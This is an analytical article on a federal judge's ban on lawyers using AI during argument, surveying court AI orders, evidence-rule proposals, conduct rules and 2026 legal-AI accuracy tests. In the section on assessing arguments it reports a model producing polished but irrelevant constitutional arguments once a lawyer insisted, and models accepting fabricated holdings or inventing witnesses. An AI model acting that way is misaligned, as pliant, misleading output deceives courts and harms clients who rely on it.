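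Some American courts have banned smart glasses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Philadelphia's courts barred the glasses from their buildings because they are hard to spot in a courtroom, and that anyone caught trying to bring them in could be arrested for criminal contempt. New York followed on July 20 with a ban covering more than 1,200 state and local courts, according to The National Law Review. The ban applies even to lawyers and court employees. The New York State Bar Association's *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings* advises people who need corrective lenses to bring an ordinary pair.

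These bans are aimed at cameras and microphones. A spokesman for Philadelphia's courts said their ban was meant to prevent the intimidation of witnesses and jurors. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was also concerned about recording, threatened members of Mark Zuckerberg's entourage with contempt for wearing Meta's AI glasses (Munis, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's entourage threatened with contempt for wearing Meta AI glasses*). But a ban on the device also stops a lawyer from reading AI answers off the lenses, and a guard at the door can enforce it without knowing what the software does.

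Rosenstengel could add a rule like this to her own rules. Judges usually have a lot of control over what people bring into their courtrooms, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, notes in EPIC's *The Verge* (2026). Enforcing the rule may get harder with time. A commentator at Above the Law, a legal news site, expects smart glasses to become as common as smartwatches, and a judge can't easily confiscate something that half the room is wearing.

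### How other courts regulate AI

*Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a database from the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives a rough picture of what other courts had done by July 2026. The firm tagged 756 entries as applying to AI used for filings or drafting and 48 as applying to research, and it had no category for use during a hearing. It marked 402 entries as suggesting caution, 161 as requiring disclosure or verification, and only five as prohibiting AI. The categories overlap, and the database mixes court decisions with rules, so these aren't counts of judges, but they suggest that outright bans are rare.

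The first order came from Brantley Starr, a federal judge in northern Texas, on May 30, 2023, according to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023). Starr didn't limit how much lawyers could use AI, but he required everyone appearing before him to file a certificate stating either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

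Michael Baylson, a federal judge in eastern Pennsylvania, added a disclosure requirement. His order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Federal Judge Issues a Standing Order*, required anyone who had used AI "in any way" to prepare a filing to say so plainly and to certify that every citation to the law or the record was accurate. The phrase "in any way" creates the same problem as Rosenstengel's undefined "AI", because read literally it requires a lawyer to disclose using a spell checker.

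Newman went further and banned AI in the preparation of any filing. His rule, which EDRM's *Judicial Orders* dates to July 14, 2023, exempts search engines such as Westlaw and Google. It also requires both sides to tell the court immediately if they discover that any filing in their case, including the opponent's, involved AI. He later invoked the ban in *Whaley v. Experian*, where the plaintiff admitted using AI and had cited cases that did not exist.

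Newman's rule is the closest of these to Rosenstengel's in form, but it bans using AI to prepare filings and doesn't cover its use at hearings. Under Rosenstengel's rule, a lawyer could have a chatbot write a brief but would have to argue it without one.

Other courts have decided they need no special rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring a certificate much like Starr's for the briefs it receives. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 after public comment, and reminded lawyers that they are responsible for the accuracy of their filings whether or not they used AI. The Illinois Supreme Court took a similar approach in its policy for the state's courts, which took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *2025 Illinois Civil Practice Guide* (2025). EconoTimes reports that lawyers don't have to disclose AI use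 under that policy, but must review AI output before submitting it.

The policy hasn't stopped Illinois state judges from adding their own requirements. For example, the 2025 order from the Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court covers a single courtroom.

A judge can issue a reminder about existing law instead of making a special rule for AI. One AI order on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page belongs to a group that its judge calls "terse reminders" to follow existing statutes and rules. Rosenstengel described her own rule in a similar way, but it goes further. A careful lawyer who checks everything can use AI and still comply with the general duties, but in her courtroom that lawyer has to put it away before arguing.

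Some of these texts may no longer be in force. EconoTimes described the Illinois policy as current in December 2026, and the Fifth Circuit adopted no rule that could expire. The orders of Starr, Baylson and Newman are less certain to remain in force, because a judge can drop an individual order as easily as adopt one. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Starr's order is best treated as no longer in force, and a lawyer appearing before Baylson or Newman should check the judge's current instructions.

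Above the Law's commentator argues that bans in particular are outdated because they date from a time when few lawyers used AI. Now that many do, the commentator says, the bans look a little ridiculous and make people respect judges less, and courts can deal with errors through fines and referrals to bar authorities instead. This is a fair point about fabricated citations, which are errors that courts can punish. It is weaker against Rosenstengel's rule, because she objected to a lawyer handing his argument over to AI, and a fine for inaccuracy would not address that.

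It isn't clear whether Rosenstengel was the first judge to bar real-time use. Lakewood Municipal Court's ban on AI that records, listens or transcribes in the courtroom is similar. It would cover a device that listens to the judge's question and suggests a reply, but apparently not a lawyer who types the question in, as Applewhite did. Other judges may well have given the same instruction aloud in a single case, and no database would record it.

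### The constitutional challenge in *Hessert*

In April 2026, a federal judge in Colorado, Nina Wang, rejected a constitutional challenge to an AI disclosure rule. The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* objected to a standing order that required an "AI Certification" with every filing, signed by everyone who had helped draft the filing. Each signer had to state whether they had used generative AI and, if so, certify that a human had reviewed the language and that the citations were real. Hessert argued that the order forced him to speak in violation of the First Amendment, violated due process and equal protection, intruded on the confidentiality of his preparations, and amounted to legislating from the bench.

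Wang found these arguments "without merit" and discussed them only briefly, at least in the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* reproduces. The post argues the point more fully, noting that courts already require lawyers to state word counts and who paid for certain briefs, among other things, and forbid them from insulting the judge or mentioning evidence that the jury may not hear. It quotes an earlier ruling that a lawyer's right to free speech in the courtroom is "extremely circumscribed".

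The *Hessert* ruling gives Rosenstengel only modest support. Another district judge's decision doesn't bind her or the appeals court above her. Hessert also objected to having to say something, while the courtroom ban restricts how a person may come up with what he says, an issue the judge in *Hessert* didn't have to consider.

The blog's argument applies better to this ban. If a judge may stop a lawyer from making certain arguments to a jury, she can probably stop him from reading out arguments a chatbot wrote. Her rule also doesn't restrict content, since a lawyer may make any point AI would have suggested as long as he makes it himself. A free-speech challenge to the ban would therefore most likely fail. A deaf lawyer who needed captions, or a criminal defendant who said the ban kept him from presenting his defense, would raise a different kind of claim, and *Hessert* offers little guidance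 on either.

### The stalled national rules on AI evidence

A national rule could override Rosenstengel's, but the main federal rulemaking project on AI dealt with evidence, the material a judge or jury uses to decide what happened. A lawyer's argument isn't evidence, as judges routinely tell jurors.

One North Carolina court has drawn this line in a single order. According to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, lawyers there need not disclose that AI helped them draft their arguments. If they used AI to create or alter evidence, they must generally disclose that 90 days before trial, so the other side has time to challenge it.

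The proposed federal Rule 707 is meant to fill a gap in the rules on experts. When an expert witness relies on AI, Evidence Rule 702 already lets the judge test whether the method is reliable. But a party might offer the AI's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition results from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability tests to that output.

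The committee published a draft in August 2025. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union thought the rule was timely, because prosecutors and others were already using AI output without experts. Most commenters thought the draft's term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

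On May 7, 2026, the committee rewrote the draft so that it covered only "artificial intelligence", normally required an expert to explain the system, and gave the opponent advance notice. It then held the proposal back for further study. It also planned to look at deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images realistic enough to pass as genuine. Under a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), the party challenging a recording would first have to show some sign of fabrication. The party offering the recording would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic.

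The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. There was still no national rule by early November. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because of the burden on litigators and because officials could not agree on how to define AI.

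Adopting Rule 707 would not have changed anything for Applewhite, because he offered the judge arguments about a record both sides already had. Rules of evidence do not govern how a lawyer comes up with arguments.

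## Getting help and handing over the advocate's work

The legal profession's conduct rules come closest to governing how a lawyer arrives at an argument. None of the coverage suggests that Rosenstengel found Applewhite in breach of one. But her central charge, that he "offloaded core legal tasks to AI", concerns the main subject of those rules, the work a lawyer owes a client. The charge is a sound criticism of how he argued that day. It needs more support as a reason to ban AI from every argument, because another lawyer could use the same software and still do the work himself.

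### Assistance and delegation

Every advocate gets help, so the charge that he has handed over his work depends on how he uses that help, not on how much he gets. A lawyer is assisted when he still decides what to say, and delegates when he repeats what someone or something else has supplied. A partner who reads a junior colleague's 40-page memo and argues two points from it has had a lot of assistance, while a lawyer who reads out one sentence because it has just appeared on his screen has delegated that sentence.

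AI can help an advocate a lot without taking over any of the advocate's work. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, used an AI system to prepare for a Supreme Court argument. He said it had predicted several lines of questioning, including one justice's question "almost verbatim". An advocate who knows the question in advance still has to decide how to answer it.

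Ho and Martin report that an internal task force of the federal courts issued interim guidance in July 2025 that similarly cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI. For an advocate at a hearing, the core tasks are presumably choosing an answer to the judge's question and deciding what the client can safely concede. Finding the right page of a deposition is useful but closer to clerical work.

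### Earlier attempts to have AI argue

In early 2023, DoNotPay, a New York startup, planned to have AI do all of an advocate's work at a hearing over a speeding ticket in California. According to Michigan Public's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court* (2023), the defendant would have worn smart glasses that recorded the proceedings and played replies from ChatGPT and other text generators through a small speaker. Engadget's *Jail threats stop AI 'robot lawyer' from making its debut in court* reports that the company's chief executive, Joshua Browder, promised the AI would whisper "exactly what to say".

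Browder dropped the plan in January, about a month before the hearing. He said several state bars had threatened the company and one official had raised the possibility of prosecution and prison, but he wouldn't say which. The plan might have failed anyway, because the software needed to record the hearing. Federal courts forbid recording, and state courts often do too.

Nobody found out how well it would have worked. In January 2025 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making deceptive claims about its chatbot. The agency's complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer.

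Jerome Dewald, a 74-year-old man representing himself in a dispute with a former employer, handed over a different part of the job, the speaking. A New York appeals court had allowed him to play a prerecorded video at his argument on March 26, 2025. *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (Neumeister, 2025) describes the video as showing a smiling young man in a sweater who introduced himself as "a humble pro se", meaning a litigant without a lawyer. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was counsel for the case. When Dewald replied that he had generated the man, she had the video shut off and told him, "I don't appreciate being misled."

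Dewald later said he tended to stumble over his words and thought the avatar would speak better. Neither Neumeister nor the other main account of the hearing reports who wrote the script, but Dewald called the arguments his own in his apology to the court. If they were, he delegated only the delivery. Although the avatar looked much stranger than a lawyer with a phone, Dewald probably kept more of the advocate's work for himself than Applewhite did. Deccan Herald's *Man employs AI avatar in legal appeal, and judge isn't amused* reports that Dewald then argued in person, often pausing to read prepared remarks from his cellphone, and mentions no objection from the judges to the phone.

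Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, tested outside the courtroom how an AI would handle *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued in the Supreme Court in October 2024. The case concerned whether people suing state officials under a federal civil rights law must first finish the state's own procedures. He explains in *Automating oral argument*, a July 2025 post, that he gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic language model, the briefs, key precedents and a few tips on Supreme Court advocacy. He then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. An AI voice read out the answers, and he spliced them into the Court's recording between the justices' questions.

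He thought the result was outstanding. The answers were clear and responsive, and a few made arguments that hadn't occurred to him, though some missed the point of a justice's question. He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

The experiment shows that a 2025 model could give good answers to hard questions when it had good briefs, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would do in a live argument. The justices had framed their questions around Unikowsky's answers, so nobody followed up on Claude's. He left out a couple of questions because they made no sense after Claude's answers. In a real argument, the justices would have asked something else at those points. He also graded the answers himself, knowing which were his. The transcript of the real argument had been public for about nine months, and he doesn't discuss whether Claude's training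 data might have included it.

Ho and Martin repeated the experiment with newer models on *TikTok v. Garland*, a case from the federal appeals court in Washington, and got similarly strong answers. On one question, the model's first reply included arguments that the government's lawyer had made only after a judge pressed him. But when a question included a ruling that the court in an earlier case never made, the model treated it as real.

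Applewhite's hearing closely resembled DoNotPay's plan, since in both the software supplied the answer and a person spoke it. But Applewhite typed the questions himself and could have rejected a reply. Unikowsky imagined going further, with a laptop on the podium and the lawyer sitting to one side, unable to reject a reply before the court heard it.

### The argument in steps

The quoted parts of Rosenstengel's order suggest an argument like this:

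1. A lawyer owes the client the lawyer's own judgment.
2. Using judgment on an argument means assessing it before making it.
3. Applewhite showed no sign of assessing the arguments his system supplied.
4. So Huffman did not get the judgment that Applewhite owed him.
5. So a total ban on AI during argument and trial is the right remedy.

The first four steps are about one lawyer at one hearing, and the fifth, which is about everyone who appears before the judge, doesn't follow from them.

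### What a lawyer owes the client

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state or a court has adopted a version of them. Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment". The rule is a slightly awkward fit for what Rosenstengel found missing, although its wording sounds like a match, because it is titled "Advisor" and mostly concerns frank advice to clients. Elsewhere in the rules, independence usually means freedom from other people's interests, such as those of an insurer who is paying the bill.

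Rule 1.1, on competence, supports the first step more firmly. It requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the case reasonably needs. A lawyer who can't discuss his own case without software probably hasn't prepared enough, and Applewhite reportedly told the judge he would be very limited without his software.

Neither rule requires lawyers to compose their own arguments. Partners routinely argue from briefs that associates wrote. The lawyer's "own judgment" therefore has to mean his own decision to adopt an argument, wherever it came from.

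The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It advised that lawyers may use AI output as a starting point but may not rely on it alone for tasks that call for professional judgment, such as negotiating a client's claims. The committee did not specifically address a lawyer who consults AI while a judge waits, but answering the judge's questions about the client's case surely calls for at least as much judgment as a negotiation does.

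The opinion also covers confidentiality, which Rule 1.6 protects. Applewhite's offline system reduces the risk that outsiders will see client information, but if the ten years of records included other clients' files, a detail from one client's case could turn up in an answer about another's. The committee warned that this kind of leak can happen even when only lawyers in the same firm use a tool. A lawyer who reads answers aloud without assessing them could disclose the detail in open court.

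Under Rule 5.3, lawyers must supervise the nonlawyers who help them. The committee drew on the same duty when it discussed AI, although software isn't an employee. The comparison is useful because few lawyers would let a new paralegal dictate their answers to a judge, however well the paralegal knew the file.

The duty of candor in Rule 3.3 gives Rosenstengel limited support. It forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court, so a lawyer who reads out an error without noticing it may not break the rule, though he would have failed in competence. In *Huffman*, the duty applies more directly to how Applewhite described his system to the judge, but there is no report that she found he had lied to her.

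Opinion 512 still appears to be the ABA's main guidance on generative AI. The Alabama State Bar relied on it in a 2026 opinion, taking the view that AI "does not create new ethical duties for lawyers" and only puts the old ones in a new setting. The ABA's opinion is advice, but an Illinois lawyer has to follow the state's version of the conduct rules, along with any that the federal court has adopted. The state supreme court's AI policy applies in state courts, and the guide from the Illinois disciplinary commission is meant to help lawyers comply. Rosenstengel's ban, which is stricter than all of these, now also applies in her courtroom.

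Bar groups in other states have mostly agreed with her that lawyers need to use their own judgment. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City committee concluded AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". The committee wants the Model Rules themselves to cover AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, include a guideline on diligence and on verifying AI-assisted work. A proposed Florida opinion would go further for AI agents, advising that they never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*).

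Unikowsky wrote in 2025 that no specific rule of professional ethics barred a lawyer from using AI during a hearing, and he doubted that accurate answers could lead to sanctions. He may still be right that no such rule exists. But a lawyer's general duties also apply in court, including the duty to prepare, and he can fail to prepare even if everything he reads out is true.

Huffman's consent might have made a difference, but none of the reports describes what Huffman knew about the system. Unikowsky argues that American courts give litigants wide freedom to choose how to present their case, and that this should include AI. A client could reasonably prefer a lawyer with good software to one without it. But agreeing to the software doesn't mean accepting an unprepared lawyer, and under the Model Rules a client who agrees to limited services is still entitled to competent ones.

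### Assessing an argument before making it

The second step is true only if the lawyer can do the assessing well before the hearing. Good advocates answer many questions almost by reflex because they worked out the answers days earlier. Unikowsky says a lawyer has two or three seconds to respond, which leaves little time to think. A lawyer who reads from an outline written the night before has also already assessed it. The step causes trouble for text generated after the judge asks her question, because the lawyer can't assess it any earlier.

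Rosenstengel wanted to see assessments of whether the answers were accurate and whether they served the client. An accurate answer can still hurt the client, though discussions of AI in court tend to concentrate on accuracy. For example, a judge might ask a disabled worker's lawyer whether the worker could have done the job without any adjustments. Answering "yes" makes the worker sound capable, but it may also concede that the employer had nothing to accommodate.

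One of Unikowsky's own examples shows why someone has to do this work. He asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side in *Williams*. The amendment has nothing to do with the case, so Claude's first response was reluctant, but it produced three polished points when he insisted. The example does show, as he says, how quickly AI can handle a difficult question. But a lawyer in front of real justices would often do better to explain that the amendment is irrelevant. The fabricated holding in the *TikTok* experiment caused a similar failure, in which a lawyer who read out the reply would have accepted a false account of the law.

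Judges let lawyers read notes that colleagues pass them during argument, and lawyers sometimes do so without much thought. A good note usually comes from someone who has worked on the case and has professional duties of their own, and it tends to be a page number or a few words that the speaker must turn into an answer. But some notes contain the whole answer, and a tired lawyer may read one out as mechanically as Applewhite read his screen. If that happened on nearly every question, a judge would object to it too, and she would probably ask the colleague to stand up and argue. She can't do that with software, which is perhaps the practical point behind Rosenstengel's remark that chatbots aren't licensed attorneys.

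Applewhite's better defense is that he had checked the system the night before, and Opinion 512 gives him some support. The ABA committee accepted that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract it summarizes afterward. By that reasoning, a careful test could justify trusting the system to find the right testimony in Huffman's record, but not to choose the arguments, because the committee said a lawyer can't rely on AI alone for that task. The defense therefore covers the search tool Applewhite described to the judge, but not the way she found he had used it.

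### Whether Huffman got what he was owed

In the third step, Rosenstengel was careful to say only that there was no sign of Applewhite assessing the replies. Such signs would have included rejecting a reply, putting it in his own words or opening the page it cited. In Wilkins's account of the order, Applewhite read almost entirely from the screen without taking his eyes off the phone. That fits Rosenstengel's description, although he could have checked the replies silently without leaving any sign. On the reported facts, she was probably right about most of his answers, and if so, the fourth step is probably right too.

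Handing over the advocate's work matters less if the AI's answers are good, because a client wants to win and a strong answer helps him whoever composed it. This is a serious objection to the ban, and it gets stronger as models improve. If a system reliably gave better answers than a particular lawyer could, a rule that made the lawyer rely on his own weaker answers would protect his judgment but hurt his client.

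Part of the reply is that someone has to notice bad answers, which is hardest when most answers are good. A lawyer who has stopped assessing them will read out the harmful concession along with everything else. But this reply supports keeping a lawyer in charge of the AI more than it supports taking the AI away. It also doesn't show that Huffman ended up worse off. Rosenstengel wrote that the episode hadn't affected her ruling, so at most Applewhite failed in a duty to him.

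### Why a total ban needs its own support

A judge who accepts the first four steps could have just told Applewhite to put the phone away. To justify a general ban, she also needs a reason to think that other lawyers would fail in the same way, or that she couldn't tell which of them were doing so. And she has to think that preventing the bad uses matters more than losing the good ones. One hearing is little evidence of what other lawyers would do. She has a stronger argument that it's hard to tell from the bench whether a lawyer is assessing an answer or just reading it.

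The argument has a larger gap for people who represent themselves, because they have no client to deprive of a lawyer's judgment. Dewald and the driver in DoNotPay's plan owed nobody professional judgment. Any justification for applying the ban to self-represented litigants has to rest on what the judge herself needs from a hearing.

The judge does have a reason to object when someone only relays a chatbot's answers. A reader who commented on Unikowsky's post asked why, if those answers are so good, judges shouldn't save time by giving the chatbot the record themselves. The question is awkward for supporters of AI advocacy. A person who only relays answers adds nothing to what the judge could get without a hearing, and she learns little about how well the argument holds up when she questions the person making it. This applies equally to lawyers and to people without one, so it supports a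 ban covering both better than the argument about clients does. But it is an argument only against delegation, because a litigant who uses software to find a document and then explains it himself still gives the judge what she needs from a hearing.

A narrower rule could forbid only reading out answers that the speaker hasn't assessed. It would match Rosenstengel's complaint almost exactly, but it would be nearly useless because any lawyer could say he had assessed the answer. To check, Rosenstengel would have to question him about his thinking, perhaps including confidential advice to his client. Applewhite would very likely have said that he complied.

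She could instead regulate what she can see. For example, she could let lawyers use software to find a document during argument but require them to open it and answer from the document itself. This rule would have allowed Applewhite's first request, which she granted, and stopped most of what followed. She would sometimes have to ask which page a lawyer was reading from, but judges already ask that. Both this rule and a total ban would be weaker at a remote hearing, where, as Unikowsky points out, a judge has no way to know whether a lawyer is reading AI answers off his monitor.

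Unikowsky suggests starting with a pilot program in which a court lets only self-represented litigants use AI at oral argument, as they see fit. A required prompt would tell the AI to cite only cases that appear in the briefs. This would address some fabricated citations. It would not stop litigants from handing the advocate's work to AI, but he doesn't regard that as a problem.

The requirement to answer from the document seems to fit Rosenstengel's charge best. Her ban is easier to enforce, and a judge who has to run a courtroom can reasonably prefer it for that. But easier enforcement would justify the ban only if lawyers lose little by not using the software.

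## Whether AI answers can be checked during a hearing

The most practical argument for the courtroom ban is that nobody can check an AI answer while a judge waits, so false answers will reach her. Typing the question and waiting for the reply must have taken up much of Applewhite's 20 to 30 seconds.

A prepared lawyer can catch a few kinds of AI error in seconds, but confirming what a court decision held usually takes minutes. In tests published in 2026, AI systems still got many legal research questions at least partly wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI systems make mistakes at hearings, or how often lawyers do when they argue without AI.

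### Four kinds of error

Invented cases are the easiest error to catch. A citation normally gives the volume and page where the decision was published, so a lawyer with a legal database open can type it in and see within seconds whether the right case comes up. A lawyer who knows the briefs can skip the search by mentioning only cases that appear in them.

Software can do this lookup too. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from appellate briefs and had AI systems search for them. All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases. But a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. The test included 132 genuine citations that a search of CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two-thirds of those, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter.

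An AI answer's misdescription of a real case is much harder to catch. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Pennsylvania brief that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must prove. The case is real, but the opinion doesn't discuss that point. A lawyer who doesn't already know the opinion well would have to read it to find the error. Even an accurate description may not be enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if the authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case.

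Automated checkers do not yet solve this problem. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 83% of the misdescribed holdings, but it averaged about 15 steps of searching and reading per excerpt, though the typical excerpt had only two citations. It also raised many false alarms, since only 41% of what it flagged was a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, was right in 76% of the cases it flagged but found only 63% of the errors. At a hearing, a lawyer who believes a false alarm may drop a good argument.

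If an AI's answer cites a page of the record, a lawyer can catch a misreading in perhaps ten seconds by opening the page and reading a few lines of testimony. Without a citation, he may have to search thousands of pages. Even the cited page won't reveal what the answer left out, such as a later passage in which the witness took the statement back.

An AI that has been given the record may still not stick to it. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined defense lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Anyone who had sat through the trial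 would have noticed the invented witnesses immediately, but Aarons took on the case only for the appeal.

A lawyer can't catch a true statement that harms the client by looking it up. If he has thought about the case, he will often see the damaging concession as soon as he reads it, but even an extra hour may not help a lawyer who hasn't. So the shortage of time is a weak objection for this kind of mistake, and the lawyer's preparation matters much more.

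### How a retrieval system answers from a case file

Applewhite's system was probably a retrieval system. Products differ in their details, but most of them work roughly like this:

1. Before the hearing, the software turns the case file into text. It runs scanned pages through character recognition, which can garble names, dates and page numbers.
2. It cuts the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and notes which document and page each one came from.
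3. It builds an index of the passages. A keyword index stores the words they contain. Another common kind stores a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning, so that a search for "fired" can also find "let go".
4. When the lawyer types in the judge's question, the software scores the passages against it and picks the best few.
5. The language model writes an answer from those passages, ideally with a page reference for each statement.

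This reduces invented sources because the model can work from real text instead of producing a plausible case name or quotation from its training. The software can also hide any reference that doesn't match a document in the file. But if the search misses a passage, the model doesn't receive it.

Suppose a judge asks whether a worker ever requested a different shift. On page 88 of his deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial), the worker says he never did. On page 140, after a break, he corrects himself and mentions an email "about mornings". The search picks page 88 because it contains the words "different shift", but misses page 140. The model answers that he never asked and cites page 88. The lawyer checks page 88, finds testimony that matches the model's answer, and wrongly tells the judge that the worker never asked.

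A model can misread a deposition even when its search works. Depositions consist mostly of a lawyer's questions and a witness's short replies, and the questions often assert things. If the opposing lawyer said "You never asked, correct?" and the witness said "No, that's wrong", a model could attribute the lawyer's assertion to the witness. This error is easier to catch because the page contradicts the model's answer.

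*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats such failures as inherent in the technology and focuses on pointing out omissions and unsupported claims so that a person can check them. This should help a lawyer prepare for a hearing, but it helps less during the hearing, when the lawyer would also have to read the list of things to check while the judge waits.

### What an offline system protects

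Keeping an AI system offline helps protect a client's confidences, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. Accuracy depends on the quality of the scanned text, the search and the model.

Working offline makes accuracy harder to achieve in some ways. An offline system can't look up a case outside its own collection or check whether a higher court overturned a decision last month. It also has to use a model that runs on the lawyer's own hardware. That rules out the leading commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, and often means using a fairly small open-weight model, which anyone can download.

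The choice of model can greatly affect how often answers are faulty. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight retrieval systems on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and a French-language civil code. An answer counted as faulty if it contained even one unsupported or contradicted claim. With keyword search and GPT-5, 8% of answers on the civil code and 20% of those on data protection were faulty. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 30% to 48% were faulty, depending on the search method and the body of law.

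Those figures probably overstate the gap today, because Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and open-weight models have improved a lot since. None of the coverage of *Huffman* identifies the model Applewhite used, so it may or may not have been much better than Llama 3.1 8B.

Das and colleagues found that most faulty answers had only one bad claim, so a lawyer skimming such an answer during a hearing would see text that was nearly all correct. They also found that questions containing a false assumption produced high error rates when people wrote them by hand. Judges ask questions like that too, sometimes by mistake and sometimes as a test, and a good advocate corrects the assumption before answering. If the AI accepts the assumption, a lawyer who repeats its answer would be agreeing to something untrue.

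### Accuracy tests published in 2026

In the best-known study in this field, Stanford researchers found that leading AI tools for legal research hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) dates the article to 2025. Both the tools and the tests have changed since then, so the study is now out of date.

The most demanding recent test is probably *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), built at the evaluation company Vals AI. Practicing lawyers wrote 413 open-ended questions about US law, each with a reference answer and a list of points that a correct answer had to contain. Thirteen AI models, all released between February and June 2026, could search the web and a case-law archive before answering. An answer passed only if it included every point on the list and all its web links led to the authorities it cited.

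The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a pass rate of 42.9%, and the weakest had 12.6%. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell to 8.7%. Judges often ask about conflicting authorities, but the models did worse when they had to reconcile several authorities or conflicting ones, with an average pass rate of 20%, compared with 30% on other questions.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the top score on this benchmark's public leaderboard rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October, so any figure here will soon be out of date.

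An answer could fail this test without being false. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 85% of the available points, and many answers failed because they left something out. The model answers in the benchmark averaged 536 words, while a lawyer at a hearing rarely needs a complete answer. But the models missed at least one of the most important points on 29.5% of questions, according to Drozdov and colleagues.

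The models also had much more time than a judge allows, up to three hours per question, and 95% of the runs finished within about 50 minutes. A tool that has to reply in 20 seconds can search much less. The shorter time matters less for finding one page in a file than for researching a point of law, but these scores may overstate how well a system would perform during argument.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested commercial products on a narrower task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states' unemployment insurance laws contained particular provisions. Westlaw's AI survey tool was right only 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI only 64%, when answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported hundreds of provisions that the answer key marked as absent, while Lexis+ AI missed most of those marked as present.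 STARA, a research system for reading statutes that some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83%.

These tests mostly concern the law, while Applewhite said he was searching a record. The closest test to that is in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), in which experienced public defenders submitted 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google retrieval tool with access to a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including made-up citations and wrong references to the source documents. That rate is high for a small, closed collection, but it includes answers that were only incomplete or long-winded, so the share that would have misled a judge was presumably lower.

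### What the count of court decisions measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up, mostly fabricated citations. On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). That is roughly triple the total of 712 in late December 2025 reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

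This count of detected cases can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and he notes that he doesn't track the larger number of fake citations that no court has addressed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have written with AI, either. The rise could reflect more errors, more use of AI, or judges and opponents who have learned to look for fake citations.

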